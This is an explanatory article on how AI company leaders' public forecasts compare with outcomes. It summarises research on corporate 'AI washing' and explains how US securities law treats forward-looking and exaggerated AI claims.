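# Corporate AI hype and how executives' AI forecasts compare with what happened

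## What an executive forecast about AI is, and what counts as its outcome

An executive forecast is a public statement by a company leader about the future state of a technology, a market or the economy. Leaders of companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) often predict what the technology will be able to do, how soon, and what will then happen to jobs, sales and output. Investors, employers and governments act on these forecasts. Critics often dismiss them as hype, meaning public claims that present a technology as more capable, nearer or more valuable than the available evidence supports. Whether a forecast is hype depends on the evidence available when it was made, so a forecast that was hype can still come true and a careful one can turn out wrong.

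In May 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that his company's executives had been "roughly right" in the technological predictions they made when its chatbot ChatGPT launched in 2022, but "pretty wrong" about the social and economic implications, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026). He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then than it had. This was Altman's own assessment, and Reuters noted that he cited no job numbers. Still, forecasters can correctly predict what AI will be able to do and, with the same information, misjudge its effects on society and the economy.

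### Four kinds of statement

In a single interview, a company leader may describe a product, announce a plan, predict the course of the economy and warn of a danger, and headlines tend to report all four as predictions. These statements need to be separated because different things would make each one false.

A claim about a present product describes what it can already do. A week after OpenAI released Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes a report on what it finds, an interview aired in which Altman gave a "vibes based estimate" that the feature does "about 5% of all tasks in the economy today". In principle anyone could have checked this the same day, but "does" is ambiguous. If it means "could do, if asked", the claim is about ability and may have been defensible. If it means that the week-old feature was already performing 5% of the economy's tasks, the claim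 was plainly false. The newsletter The AI Corner reproduced the remark and took the stronger reading, under a heading that described the feature as already handling those tasks, and left out the "vibes based" qualifier.

A target is something a company says it will do itself. In March 2026 Fortune (2026) reported Altman's plans for gigawatt data centre campuses, each drawing about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, with the ultimate goal of making AI "too cheap to meter". OpenAI has considerable control over whether the campuses are built, but less over the price of AI, which also depends on competitors, chips and electricity. The slogan has no figure or date. Altman's statement that OpenAI would not list on the stock market in 2026, reported that September (Revell, 2026), is much easier to hold him to because it has a deadline, anyone can see whether the listing took place,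 and the company makes the decision.

No single company determines whether a forecast about the world comes true. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a forecast that has a deadline but no measure for judging it. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) have the same problem. The industry uses the term for an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can do, but there is no agreed test for it. Some people mean a system that matches human experts on examinations and research problems. Others mean one that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which also depends on cost, reliability and the practical difficulties of real workplaces. A leader who predicts AGI by a given year may therefore be predicting a laboratory result or a major change in the labour market, and could be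 right under one definition and wrong under the other.

A conditional warning describes a harm that may come, usually unless somebody acts. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a Vatican conference in May 2026 that there was "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Nothing that happens next year can refute that claim, because it states only a possibility. A warning may also fail to come true because people heeded it in time. In Sydney, Altman defended his earlier alarm about jobs as a warning of this kind, saying that he had seen "a real risk we should probably talk about" and that it might yet arrive. But in 2025 he had said flatly that "a lot of jobs will go away", according to Rogelberg's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI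 jobs* (2026). That was a forecast, though an undated one, and calling it a warning afterwards makes it look harder to refute than it was.

A statement worded as a forecast can also be a promise. In September 2026 Altman told Axios, "I suspect that from here on, we are going to be paced" by progress on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and safety. He worded this as a forecast, as though OpenAI did not control its own speed. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* treats it as a promise to release models more slowly than capability allows, which seems the fairer way to judge it.

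### From capability to economic effect

Forecasts about the world differ in which stage of AI's progress they concern. An AI system first has to be able to do a task. Then someone has to build that ability into a product, customers have to adopt it, their firms have to gain or lose something measurable from it, and enough firms have to do so to change national statistics. The evidence is different for each stage.

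| Link | What it means | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What an AI system can do in a test or demonstration | Benchmark scores, solved problems, public trials |
| Product | Something customers can obtain and depend on | Release dates, prices, error rates in ordinary use |
| Adoption | The share of firms, workers or tasks in which AI is in use | Surveys and usage records |
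| Firm-level effect | A change in a firm's costs, sales or productivity (output per hour worked or per worker) | Company accounts, comparisons of staff with and without the tool |
| Economy-wide effect | A change in a country's employment, wages or productivity | Official statistics |

Altman's own use of AI for email and messages shows how progress can stall partway. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, he imagined office software in which people's AI agents would settle most matters with one another and consult their owners only when necessary. An AI agent carries out a task of several steps on its own, using software along the way, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. Cowen asked how far OpenAI was from having such a thing for internal use, and Altman said, "Very far". By May 2026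 he had tried letting AI write his emails and Slack messages, but he found it "surprisingly dehumanising to watch", as Morrissey reported in *'Surprisingly dehumanising'*, and went back to answering some of them himself. In August he told the podcaster David Senra that he still pasted text between messaging apps, although he had access to Codex, OpenAI's own agent. This is one man's anecdote, but he adopted the product only partly, and it is hard to think of a customer with more reason to adopt it.

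Altman has blamed different links for the delay on different occasions. Early in 2026 he blamed adoption, calling the "diffusion" of AI into the economy "surprisingly slow" in remarks that Maney's (2026) *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and the other AI kingpins* took from The New York Times. In Sydney he said that companies were at last adopting AI and spending heavily on it, and then asked, "where is the revenue?" He seemed to be asking about the firm-level effect, which he said would take a bit longer. By August, in the Senra interview, he was calling the shortfall "mostly a product failure". He said the technical pieces existed but nobody had yet put them together as Apple did for the smartphone, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. In the same interview he also blamed inertia, since people keep buying from the same company and working in the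 same way.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If the missing piece is a well-designed product, one good release could bring the delayed effects quickly. If the obstacle is habit, better products will help only so much, and the old timetable was wrong by years. Altman's summary, that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", fits either explanation. The Next Web pointed out that he did not say how far off the timelines were or which of OpenAI's forecasts he now thought were wrong.

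Evidence on even neighbouring links can differ at the same moment. Rogelberg reports that technology companies had cut more than 115,000 jobs in 2026 by late May, close to the 124,000 cut in the whole previous year, and that Meta, Amazon and Snap were among the firms that cited AI as a cause. Rogelberg also reports that the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, had found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations, or in how long people stay unemployed, in the jobs most exposed to AI. These findings are compatible because layoffs that are large for one industry can be very small relative to the American labour force. A company's statement that AI caused its cuts is also weaker evidence than a measurement of what AI did.

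Forecasts about the end of the chain are much riskier than forecasts about its early steps, which is easy to forget when the first step has just succeeded. Suppose a capability already exists, and each of the four remaining steps has an 80% chance of happening by the forecaster's date, provided the step before it has happened. The chance that the economy-wide effect arrives on time is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The 80% is invented for the example, and at 90% a step the chance would be about 66%. But unless some steps are certain, the whole sequence is less likely to finish on schedule than any one step, so someone who is fairly confident about every step may still do better to forecast that the effect won't arrive on time.

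The chain is a simplification, because effects can skip steps. Data centre construction has added 200,000 American jobs since 2022, according to Goldman Sachs research that the bank's chief executive, David Solomon, cited and Rogelberg repeated. Those jobs exist because companies expect offices to adopt AI successfully, and depend little on whether any office has done so. An executive forecast can therefore affect the economy well before anybody can tell whether it was right.

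The outcome of a forecast is the measured state of the world at its deadline, taken from a source the forecaster does not control where one exists. It must measure what the forecast was about. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has predicted that AI will be able to automate most white-collar work within 18 months. Taken literally, that is a forecast about capability, so neither steady office employment nor a wave of redundancies at the end of the period would by itself show whether he was right. Most listeners will have heard a prediction about their jobs, though, and a speaker who knows this bears some responsibility for the misunderstanding. A fair score requires choosing the measure before the result is known.

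### Altman, Amodei and Musk

Three leaders made many of the best-known AI forecasts, and each has a different kind of commercial interest in how people receive them.

Altman holds no equity in OpenAI apart from a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran, according to *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026). He now regrets not taking equity, partly because he thinks it has made people trust him less. His small stake does not mean he is disinterested. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, before he ruled one out for that year, and *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) points to possible conflicts between his duties at the company and his extensive personal investments.

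Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has a more conventional financial stake. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and the next day each of its seven co-founders, including Amodei, held shares worth about $20 billion, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Each had also sold roughly $280 million of shares in the offering. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy, though the pledge is not legally binding. Together they control 50.1% of the shareholder votes.

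Elon Musk's interests are the most tangled. He runs the electric-car maker Tesla, whose prospects he has tied to driverless cars, and he founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, and sold shares to the public that summer. Musk controls more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX but only about a fifth at Tesla, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* (2026). Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), citing SpaceX's prospectus, reports that Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, has a contract to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Musk therefore gains from growing demand for Anthropic's Claude as well as for Grok.

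### Error and dishonesty

A failed forecast isn't necessarily a lie, even with this much money involved. Whether a forecast was dishonest depends on what the speaker believed at the time, and the outcome is only indirect evidence of that. Even an honest forecaster who correctly gives events a 70% chance will see about three in ten fail to happen. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) describes many of Altman's statements as closer to "hustles" or "pitches" than to serious thought about the future, but allows that they may be sincere.

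The timing of a changed forecast also proves little about an executive's sincerity. Altman and Amodei both softened their predictions about jobs in the spring of 2026, while their companies were preparing to sell shares, a coincidence Rogelberg noted in a headline. They may have wanted to avoid alarming investors, but the Yale figures would have given a sincere forecaster reason to make the same change in the same month, so the timing fits both explanations about equally well. Amodei has since conceded that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they have not yet delivered on their promises, but this doesn't show whether the people who made the promises believed them.

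A forecast that misses its date by three years is weaker evidence of lying than a staged demonstration, an internal document that contradicts the public line, or an executive telling customers one thing and regulators another. Repeated, uncorrected errors in the same direction suggest bias or carelessness, which are faults but not the same as lying. Claims about present products deserve the least leniency, because the company already has the facts when its leader speaks.

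## Why company leaders overstate AI

Company leaders' forecasts of AI's economic effects have mostly been too optimistic. If the leaders were merely uncertain, their forecasts would be too pessimistic about as often. The simplest explanation is that leaders benefit from optimism. It can raise a company's share price, attract money and staff, and push rivals to follow, and the speaker loses little if the forecast proves wrong. There is evidence for each of these effects, but most of it comes from ordinary companies that use AI rather than the laboratories that build it.

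### What optimism brings a company

In April 2026 Allbirds, a shoe company that had fallen out of fashion, announced vague plans to move into AI, and its shares rose about 600%, Fortune (2026) reported. The company planned to rename itself NewBird AI. This is an extreme case, and the typical gain from talking about AI is a fraction of one per cent.

A higher valuation matters most to a company that needs cash. To raise $1 billion, owners give up 5% of a company valued at $20 billion, counting the new money, but 10% of one valued at $10 billion. The management scholars Hamel and Zanini (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Hype Gap* that bold claims about jobs, AGI and productivity supplied the rationale for the whole boom in AI capital spending. Optimism should also help with hiring, because technology companies pay engineers partly in shares, but there is little evidence for this. Ju (2025), in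 *Caught up in the AI rat race*, cites earlier research in which companies under technological pressure disclosed more about the skills they wanted in order to find suitable staff, but this doesn't show that they exaggerated to attract them.

Once one company announces an ambitious AI plan, competitors that stay silent can look backward. "CEOs have to message to investors that they are not falling behind," the analyst Michael Ni said in The Daily Upside's *With AI Washing, C-Suite Lets Tech Take the Credit and the Blame*. Ju tested whether such pressure leads to AI washing, which means overstating a firm's own use of, or investment in, AI. Ju ranked each company among its peers on how much it discussed AI investments it had already made and on the share of its staff with AI skills, and treated the difference between the two ranks as the degree of overstatement. Ju measured pressure as rivals'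 accumulated research spending relative to the company's own. When pressure was one standard deviation higher (a typical-sized difference between companies), the gap between the ranks was wider by about 0.8 of a rank on a ten-step scale.

Something else might drive both rivals' spending and a company's exaggeration, so Ju also tested the result using state tax credits that raise research spending at rivals based elsewhere but not at the company itself. The result held, and it was stronger both for companies that led their peers in AI investment and for those that lagged. Ju suggests that laggards want to look modern, while leaders want to discourage newcomers and steer the industry's standards towards what they do well.

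Executives risk little by overstating AI partly because so much of their talk concerns the future. For *AI and Productivity* (2026), researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis used a language model to sort sentences from 490,000 earnings calls, in which executives of listed companies present quarterly results to investors. About 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity referred to future gains, compared with roughly three-quarters of other sentences about productivity. The pattern was the same in 2025 as in 2023. Nobody can refute a future gain on the day an executive announces it, and the executive can later postpone the promise or shrink it, a habit described in Copenhagen Business School's *Leaders extend hope when AI projects fail to deliver on promises*. Regulators can punish false claims, but the Fortune article quoted in Katie Couric Media's *Companies Are Hyping AI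 the Same Way They Talked Up Sustainability* argues that the expected gain from AI washing far exceeds the expected penalty.

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) belongs to a school of research that treats forecasts as attempts to bring about the future they describe. A promise about a technology draws attention, which helps its backers raise money. Researchers then choose projects that fit the promise, suppliers prepare for the demand, and rivals who privately doubt the promise invest anyway in case it comes true. Once enough people are acting on the promise, companies and governments are expected to act on it too, and have to explain themselves if they don't.

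Sociologists call a statement performative when it helps bring about what it describes. For example, a rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause the failure, because depositors who believe it withdraw their money. Alvial-Palavicino (2015), in *The Future as Practice*, uses the term for the part that expectations play in forming technical fields. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that this effect occurs especially before a product reaches the market, when its usefulness is unproven and it still needs funding.

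Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applies these ideas to two essays from late 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, and finds much the same rhetorical strategy in both, although they carry it out differently. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that AGI attracted unprecedented investment despite having no clear definition. On this theory, the vagueness helps attract support because investors, engineers and politicians can each back the version they prefer.

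If the theory is right, optimistic forecasts should influence AI's capabilities more than its economic effects. A forecast that AI models will improve can attract the money that pays for the chips and researchers that improve them. A forecast that offices will reorganise around AI by a certain year has much less influence on the outcome, because customers decide whether to reorganise. The same optimism could therefore produce good forecasts of capability and poor forecasts of productivity. However, the theory can explain almost any result, since a promise that comes true can be taken as evidence that expectations mobilised people, and one that fails as evidence that they did not mobilise enough of them. This makes the theory better at explaining why leaders make promises than at predicting which ones they will keep.

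### Whether companies do what they say

In *AI Washing* (2025), Boyuan Li, a finance researcher at the University of Florida, measured the gap between what firms say about their AI investment ("AI talk") and what they measurably do ("AI walk"). Li used earnings calls from the start of 2016 to the middle of 2024 to study 721 listed American companies outside the technology industries, all of which had discussed AI on at least one call.

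To measure talk, Li used only the executives' prepared remarks and left out the questions from analysts. A language-processing program learned from each year's transcripts which 100 terms executives used most nearly as they used "AI", and gave each a similarity score. ChatGPT then read the passages containing those terms and answered set questions about them, including whether the company was investing, whether it was relying on outside partners and whether the investment needed staff with AI skills. Li kept only passages about developing AI in house and calculated:

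AI talk = 100 × (sum of each term's similarity score × the number of times it occurs) ÷ total words

Suppose the remarks are 4,000 words long and contain two qualifying terms, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7. AI talk is then 100 × 1.6 ÷ 4,000, or 0.04. In Li's 2025 draft, at least three-quarters of company-quarters scored zero, and a score of 0.04 would come close to the top 5%. A company that ranks as a heavy AI talker may therefore have mentioned its own AI development only two or three times on a call.

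AI walk comes from employees' online résumés:

AI walk = 100 × AI-related positions in the quarter ÷ all positions with descriptions in the previous quarter

Li checked both measures against patents. Companies that scored higher on walk later filed more AI patents, and more valuable ones, while talk did not predict patenting.

Li's main test was whether companies' talk about AI in the previous eight quarters predicts their walk now. Companies that talk more tend to employ more AI staff later, but large, rich, research-heavy companies do more of both. When Li compared each company only with itself over time, the link disappeared. In the draft, one standard deviation more talk than usual in any of those eight quarters went with a change in walk of at most 0.005 of a standard deviation. So an investor could learn something from one company talking about AI more than another, but almost nothing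 from a company talking about it more than it used to. In the draft's data from before 2019, a company's extra talk did predict hiring. Perhaps early on mainly the companies building something mentioned AI, and later everyone did.

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, found the same pattern in about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China between 2018 and mid-2025. They measured rhetoric by multiplying the frequency of AI keywords by a factor that rises when a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, rates a company's charts as not supporting its wording. Their measure of action combines patent quality, spending on software and similar assets, and the share of pay that goes to research staff. Companies with more rhetoric invested more than others, but the link disappeared when each company was compared with itself over time. Among companies short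 of finance, increases in rhetoric preceded slightly lower investment. The action index is weak because it captures technical investment in general, so a company could score well without investing in AI.

Other evidence is more favorable to companies that talk about AI. In *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Cao, Liu, Qiu and Zhao examined American annual reports from 2010 to 2023. Companies with more AI-skilled staff were more likely to mention AI, and mentions were associated with later growth in sales, employment, capital investment and research. This need not contradict Li, who also found that companies that talk about AI outdo those that don't. Executives may also choose their words more carefully in annual reports, which are more formal than earnings calls.

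### The reward for talking, and who collects it

The 2026 conference poster of Li's *AI Washing* contains the latest findings on share prices. It defines talk as plans for future in-house investment, which is closer to a forecast than the 2025 draft's definition, investment already under way. One standard deviation more talk went with a gain of 0.2%, relative to the market, over the three days around the results announcement, but within a year this had turned into a loss of 1.9%. One standard deviation more walk went with no immediate gain, but with a gain of 9.3% over twelve months.

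The reversal is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 2025 draft estimated the yearly gain from walk at about 25%, and found that talk lost its reward only where no AI hiring followed. Wen and Guo report a gain of about 1.2% in the days around Chinese companies' results, then a sharp fall within 180 days for companies that talked a lot and invested little. But they identify those companies partly by investment over the following year, so nobody could have picked them out at the time. *Speculation in the Age of AI*, by a third team, found that investors overvalued AI-washing companies for about three quarters.

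A 0.2% gain adds $20 million to the value of a $10 billion company, and $100,000 to the holdings of a chief executive who owns $50 million of its shares. That seems a weak motive for deception, but it is stronger when the company is about to sell new shares. In the week before such a sale, companies in Li's sample talked about AI much more without hiring more AI staff, and investors rewarded the talk about seven times as strongly as at other times.

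Li also looked at how closely a chief executive's wealth follows the share price. This is measured by delta, the change in the executive's wealth when the price moves by 1%. An executive with $50 million of shares has a delta of $500,000. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gave every company a reason to mention AI at the same moment. Before the release, AI talk and hiring had moved in parallel at high-delta and low-delta companies. About two quarters afterwards, the high-delta companies began to talk about AI significantly more, with no matching rise in AI hiring. This is the most direct evidence for the incentive argument, although chief executives with large holdings differ in other ways. Many founded their companies, and founders may be unusually excited about new technology regardless of the share price.

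Li counts 246 incidents of AI washing up to mid-2022, cases where a company talked about AI but did no AI hiring in the next two years. They were most common among manufacturers and among smaller companies with less physical capital. But a company may have trained its existing staff, changed its mind or failed to recruit, and none of these is deceit. The data end in mid-2024, so plans that executives announced after ChatGPT's release had less than two years to show up. In the draft, a company's identity and the other controls account for about 93% of the variation in AI hiring, which leaves little for AI talk to predict. The study also excludes the technology companies whose leaders make the most famous forecasts and covers what companies say about their own investment, so it doesn't show whether Altman, Amodei or Musk exaggerates what AI will do to the world.

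### More talk, diluted

Companies' statements about AI can be checked against their actions to detect AI washing, and they can also be classified by what they describe. For *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, Karasan (2026) collected 26,279 passages mentioning AI from about 33,000 documents that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. Karasan counted a passage as operational if it named the company or one of its units, an AI technology and an application, and stated that the technology was already in use. For example, "We use machine learning to route customer requests" is operational, but a plan to build such a system is not.

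| | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI passages per 100 filings | 29.31 | 185.38 |
| Operational passages per 100 filings | 7.55 | 24.94 |
| Operational share of AI passages | 25.76% | 13.45% |
| Share describing plans | 7.04% | 5.97% |
| General or uncertain share | 66.36% | 80.58% |

AI passages thus became 6.3 times as frequent and statements of actual use 3.3 times as frequent, so the share describing use roughly halved. Karasan calls this dilution, as distinct from displacement, in which general talk would replace reports of use and their number would fall as well as their share. A reader who took the volume of AI talk as a measure of AI use would overestimate its growth by a wide margin, while one who looked only at the falling share might conclude that companies were using AI less, even though their reports of using it had more than tripled in frequency.

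The new material in SEC filings is weaker evidence of executives overpromising than one might expect. About 89% of the increase fell outside the operational category, but the share of passages describing plans did not rise. Most of the growth was in the general or uncertain category, which can include warnings about risk or boasts. SEC filings carry legal risk, which may be why the promises are more conspicuous on earnings calls. Reports of use were flat in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and nearly tripled in 2024. Karasan describes this as a pattern in the annual figures and did not test for a lag.

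A small language model classified the passages and missed almost half of the operational ones. Karasan had 1,000 passages checked by hand, with some help from another AI model, and used the errors to correct the totals. The share also fell within industries and in annual reports alone. The figures count passages rather than uses, so a company may be counted five times for describing one chatbot five times, and nobody verified that the systems were running.

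### Whether spending followed the talk

The number of sentences mentioning AI on earnings calls rose more than fivefold after ChatGPT's release. In *AI Hype or Reality?*, Federal Reserve economists Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues (2024) asked whether this was "cheap talk" and found that capital and research spending had not risen to match.

In *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, Kalyani and Li (2026) counted positive and negative words in companies' sentences about AI and labelled companies with unusually favourable scores "AI-positive". (Huiyu Li of the San Francisco Fed is not the Li of the AI washing study.) In 2023 these companies' investment grew more slowly than other companies', but in the first three quarters of 2025 it grew about 25 percentage points faster. Kalyani told Fortune that the 2024 work had found no link between talk and investment, and that the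 link had strengthened since. The article appears on Allwork.Space as *AI May Be Erasing The Value Of Its Own Productivity Gains* (2026).

Overall, talk about AI came first and spending followed, but most of the spending came from very few companies. Of the 11 points that AI-positive companies added to the growth of physical investment in 2025, the largest 1% of firms contributed 10, mostly from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Many of the other AI-positive companies did not increase their investment significantly. The Fed's result and Boyuan Li's can both be true because Boyuan Li left out the technology companies, which did most of the spending. Kalyani and Li also relabel companies every quarter, so the AI-positive companies of 2025 are not necessarily those of 2023, and the study can't show that particular companies did what they said they would.

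Smaller companies' talk about AI may have mattered indirectly. According to Kalyani and Li, the largest companies were building data centres in response to demand for AI services, including from these smaller firms. This looks much like the sociologists' account, in which one group's expectations give another group a reason to build. If demand falls short, a few large companies will bear most of the cost.

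### Other explanations for optimism

Diehl takes a fully cynical view in *AGI Discourse as Kayfabe*, arguing that AI leaders who talk about AGI are insincere and are performing, like professional wrestlers who pretend a staged fight is real. That is hard to reconcile with their companies' spending. Amazon alone spent $34.2 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2025. Executives do waste shareholders' money, but they seldom waste that much on a future they think is fictional. Critics can overstate their case too. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* claims that AI firms constantly assert that AGI is "months or weeks away", which is far from Altman's forecast for 2030.

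A manager can also be both sincere and self-interested. Ju draws on self-justification theory, the idea that people adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already done. A manager who overstates the company's AI may reason that the claim will attract the capital to pay for the missing technology and will then be true. A manager who reasons this way probably doesn't feel dishonest.

Public forecasts can be too optimistic even if no forecaster has a motive to exaggerate, provided the most optimistic people get the most attention. Suppose, for illustration, that ten founders each estimate how long a breakthrough will take, and their estimates follow a bell curve centred on the correct answer of ten years, with a standard deviation of three years. The group is unbiased, but its most optimistic member will on average say about five and a half years. If that founder raises the most money, hires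 the most staff and gives the most interviews, the public will hear forecasts that are far too early, although nobody lied and nobody's pay affected the estimate. This selection could account for part of the overstatement that people attribute to greed. In the Chinese data, companies that engaged in AI washing had also talked more than their peers about blockchain and the metaverse between 2017 and 2021, with no sign of related business afterwards. That habit can't come from a considered belief about AI, but it might come from an attraction to whatever is new as easily as from calculation.

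Leaders may also know things that outsiders don't. *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies* (Jha, Qian and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that managers have information that share prices don't yet reflect and can convey it on earnings calls. This is especially plausible at AI laboratories, where leaders see models before the public does. If their forecasts draw on private information, they should forecast capability better than economic effects, because that information is about their models and hardly at all about how quickly an insurance company will reorganise its claims department. The incentive argument doesn't predict this difference, since a leader who was only selling would presumably exaggerate both. Altman's view that OpenAI was roughly right about the technology and pretty wrong about society fits the private-information explanation. But the self-fulfilling account predicts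 the same pattern, and Altman's assessment of his own company can't show which explanation is right.

Companies can also have reason to understate their use of AI. A company that has found a profitable use may keep quiet so that rivals don't copy it, which Ju calls AI hushing. Ju found that competitive pressure raised both AI investment and talk about it, but raised talk more. Ju's measure can't show that companies overstate AI on average, because it compares ranks within a group of peers, so when one company's talk ranks above its investment, another's must rank below. It also covers only claims about investments already made, not forecasts.

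Fear of public reaction can also restrain leaders. A prediction that AI will soon do most office work impresses investors but alarms employees, voters and customers' staff. Altman and Amodei gave softer forecasts about jobs in the spring of 2026, before their companies' planned share sales, which shows that the bolder forecast is not always the more commercially convenient one. Incentives can explain a forecast only if analysts identify beforehand which audience the speaker most needs to please, because otherwise they fit bold and mild forecasts equally well.

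## What the law does about exaggerated AI claims

American regulators can punish a company for lying about what its AI product does today, but they can seldom do much about an executive who predicts what AI will do in five years. Securities law forbids untrue statements of material fact, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A court can check whether "our software takes orders without staff" was true when an executive said it. For a forecast that can't be checked yet, such as "our software will replace most order-takers by 2030", the court can ask only whether the speaker believed it and had any grounds for it.

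In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a pharmacy company's share offering, the Supreme Court held that an opinion isn't a false statement just because it proves wrong. A speaker can still break the law by stating an opinion they don't hold, including a false fact in it, or leaving out something about its basis that would surprise a reasonable investor. An executive who says "we believe our model is the most accurate on the market" may therefore break the law if the company never compared it with any other.

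### The safe harbour for forecasts

Congress gave forecasts extra protection in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Companies had feared that shareholders would sue whenever a projection failed, and Congress wanted them to publish projections in good faith "without fear of open-ended liability", as quoted in *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a guide by the law firm Venable. The guide adds that shareholders now routinely sue over failed projections anyway.

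U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5* provides a safe harbour for companies that file regular reports with the SEC, and for people speaking for them, when a private party sues over a forward-looking statement. The company is not liable if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the result differ. It is also not liable if the statement was immaterial, or if the shareholder can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false or misleading.

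Because the word "or" joins these conditions, a forecast without any warnings is still protected unless the shareholder can prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. Recklessness is not enough. A forecast with good warnings appears to be protected even if the speaker knew it was false, and several appeals courts have read the statute that way. On an earnings call, the speaker can meet the warning requirement by saying that a statement is a forecast, that results may differ and that a particular public document lists the risks, which is why so many calls open with a paragraph about forward-looking statements.

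Courts have disagreed about how good the warnings must be. According to a commentary from the law firm Paul Weiss, a federal appeals court held in *Asher* that shareholders were entitled to gather evidence about a company's warnings unless the warnings had identified the risk that materialised. This worried companies because gathering evidence is expensive and exposes internal emails. About two years later, the firm concluded that the safe harbour had survived. The ruling gives AI companies a reason to warn investors that "most of our trial customers have not yet agreed to pay" instead of "AI may not develop as expected".

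The safe harbour covers projections of revenue and other financial items, management's plans for its products, statements of future economic performance, and the assumptions behind any of these. It doesn't cover forecasts connected with a company's initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. It also excludes companies that issue penny stock or have been under certain fraud orders in the previous three years. It therefore didn't cover forecasts Anthropic made in connection with its November 2026 offering, but the company can use it for ordinary forecasts now that its shares are listed. Companies outside the safe harbour can still rely on an older doctrine developed by judges, under which specific warnings can protect a forecast from liability.

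Altman's forecast that AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030 doesn't obviously fit the statute's definition either, since it concerns neither OpenAI's finances nor its plans. This matters little for him, because a shareholder who sued over the forecast would still have to show both that he didn't believe it or had concealed something important about its basis, and that investors relied on it when they bought or sold shares. Musk's forecasts about Tesla's own driverless technology fit the definition much better. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a shareholder suit over Tesla's statements about self-driving, partly because some of them concerned future plans.

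The safe harbour blocks only private lawsuits, so the SEC can still act against a baseless forecast. It did so in August 2026 against GenesisAI, a start-up that had planned an online marketplace for AI models. In 2019 the company's fundraising page showed a graph of revenue rising from zero in mid-2020 to $250 million in 2024, with a note that the forecast was not guaranteed. According to the SEC's complaint (2026), the company had no customer agreements to support the graph and was still testing its marketplace. Its revenue in 2024 was about $40,000, mostly from an email tool.

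The SEC charged GenesisAI and its founder, Archil Cheishvili, with negligence for publishing a forecast without a reasonable basis. The complaint also alleged that the company's "over 25 partnerships" were only non-binding memoranda, and that its valuations of up to $204 million rested on Cheishvili's own comparisons. The defendants had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors. They settled without admitting the allegations, and Cheishvili agreed to return $50,000 plus about $9,000 in interest and pay a $50,000 penalty, subject to court approval (SEC, *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili*, 2026). The case shows that a disclaimer doesn't excuse a baseless forecast, at least when the SEC is suing. But the SEC filed the case more than six years after the forecast appeared.

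### Puffery

Courts use the term puffery for a boast so vague or so obviously exaggerated that no reasonable person would rely on it. A chief executive can usually call a product "revolutionary" without legal risk, but a claim that it completes 95% of orders unaided can be checked. The doctrine keeps trivial boasts out of court, but it also gives executives a reason to be vague. Courts also assume that reasonable investors don't rely on such boasts, which is doubtful given the evidence that share prices rise slightly after executives talk about AI.

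Context can turn a boast into a factual claim. An executive who calls demand "strong" after most customers have cancelled may mislead investors even without giving a figure. The line between boast and factual claim is therefore uncertain, and judges can reasonably treat similar words differently from case to case.

### What companies said their AI was already doing

In March 2024 the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had told the public since 2019 that it fed clients' data into AI that could predict which companies were "about to make it big". The SEC found that Delphia did not have the AI capabilities it claimed, so the fault lay in what it said about its existing technology rather than in a forecast. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts",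 claims that the SEC found false or misleading. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

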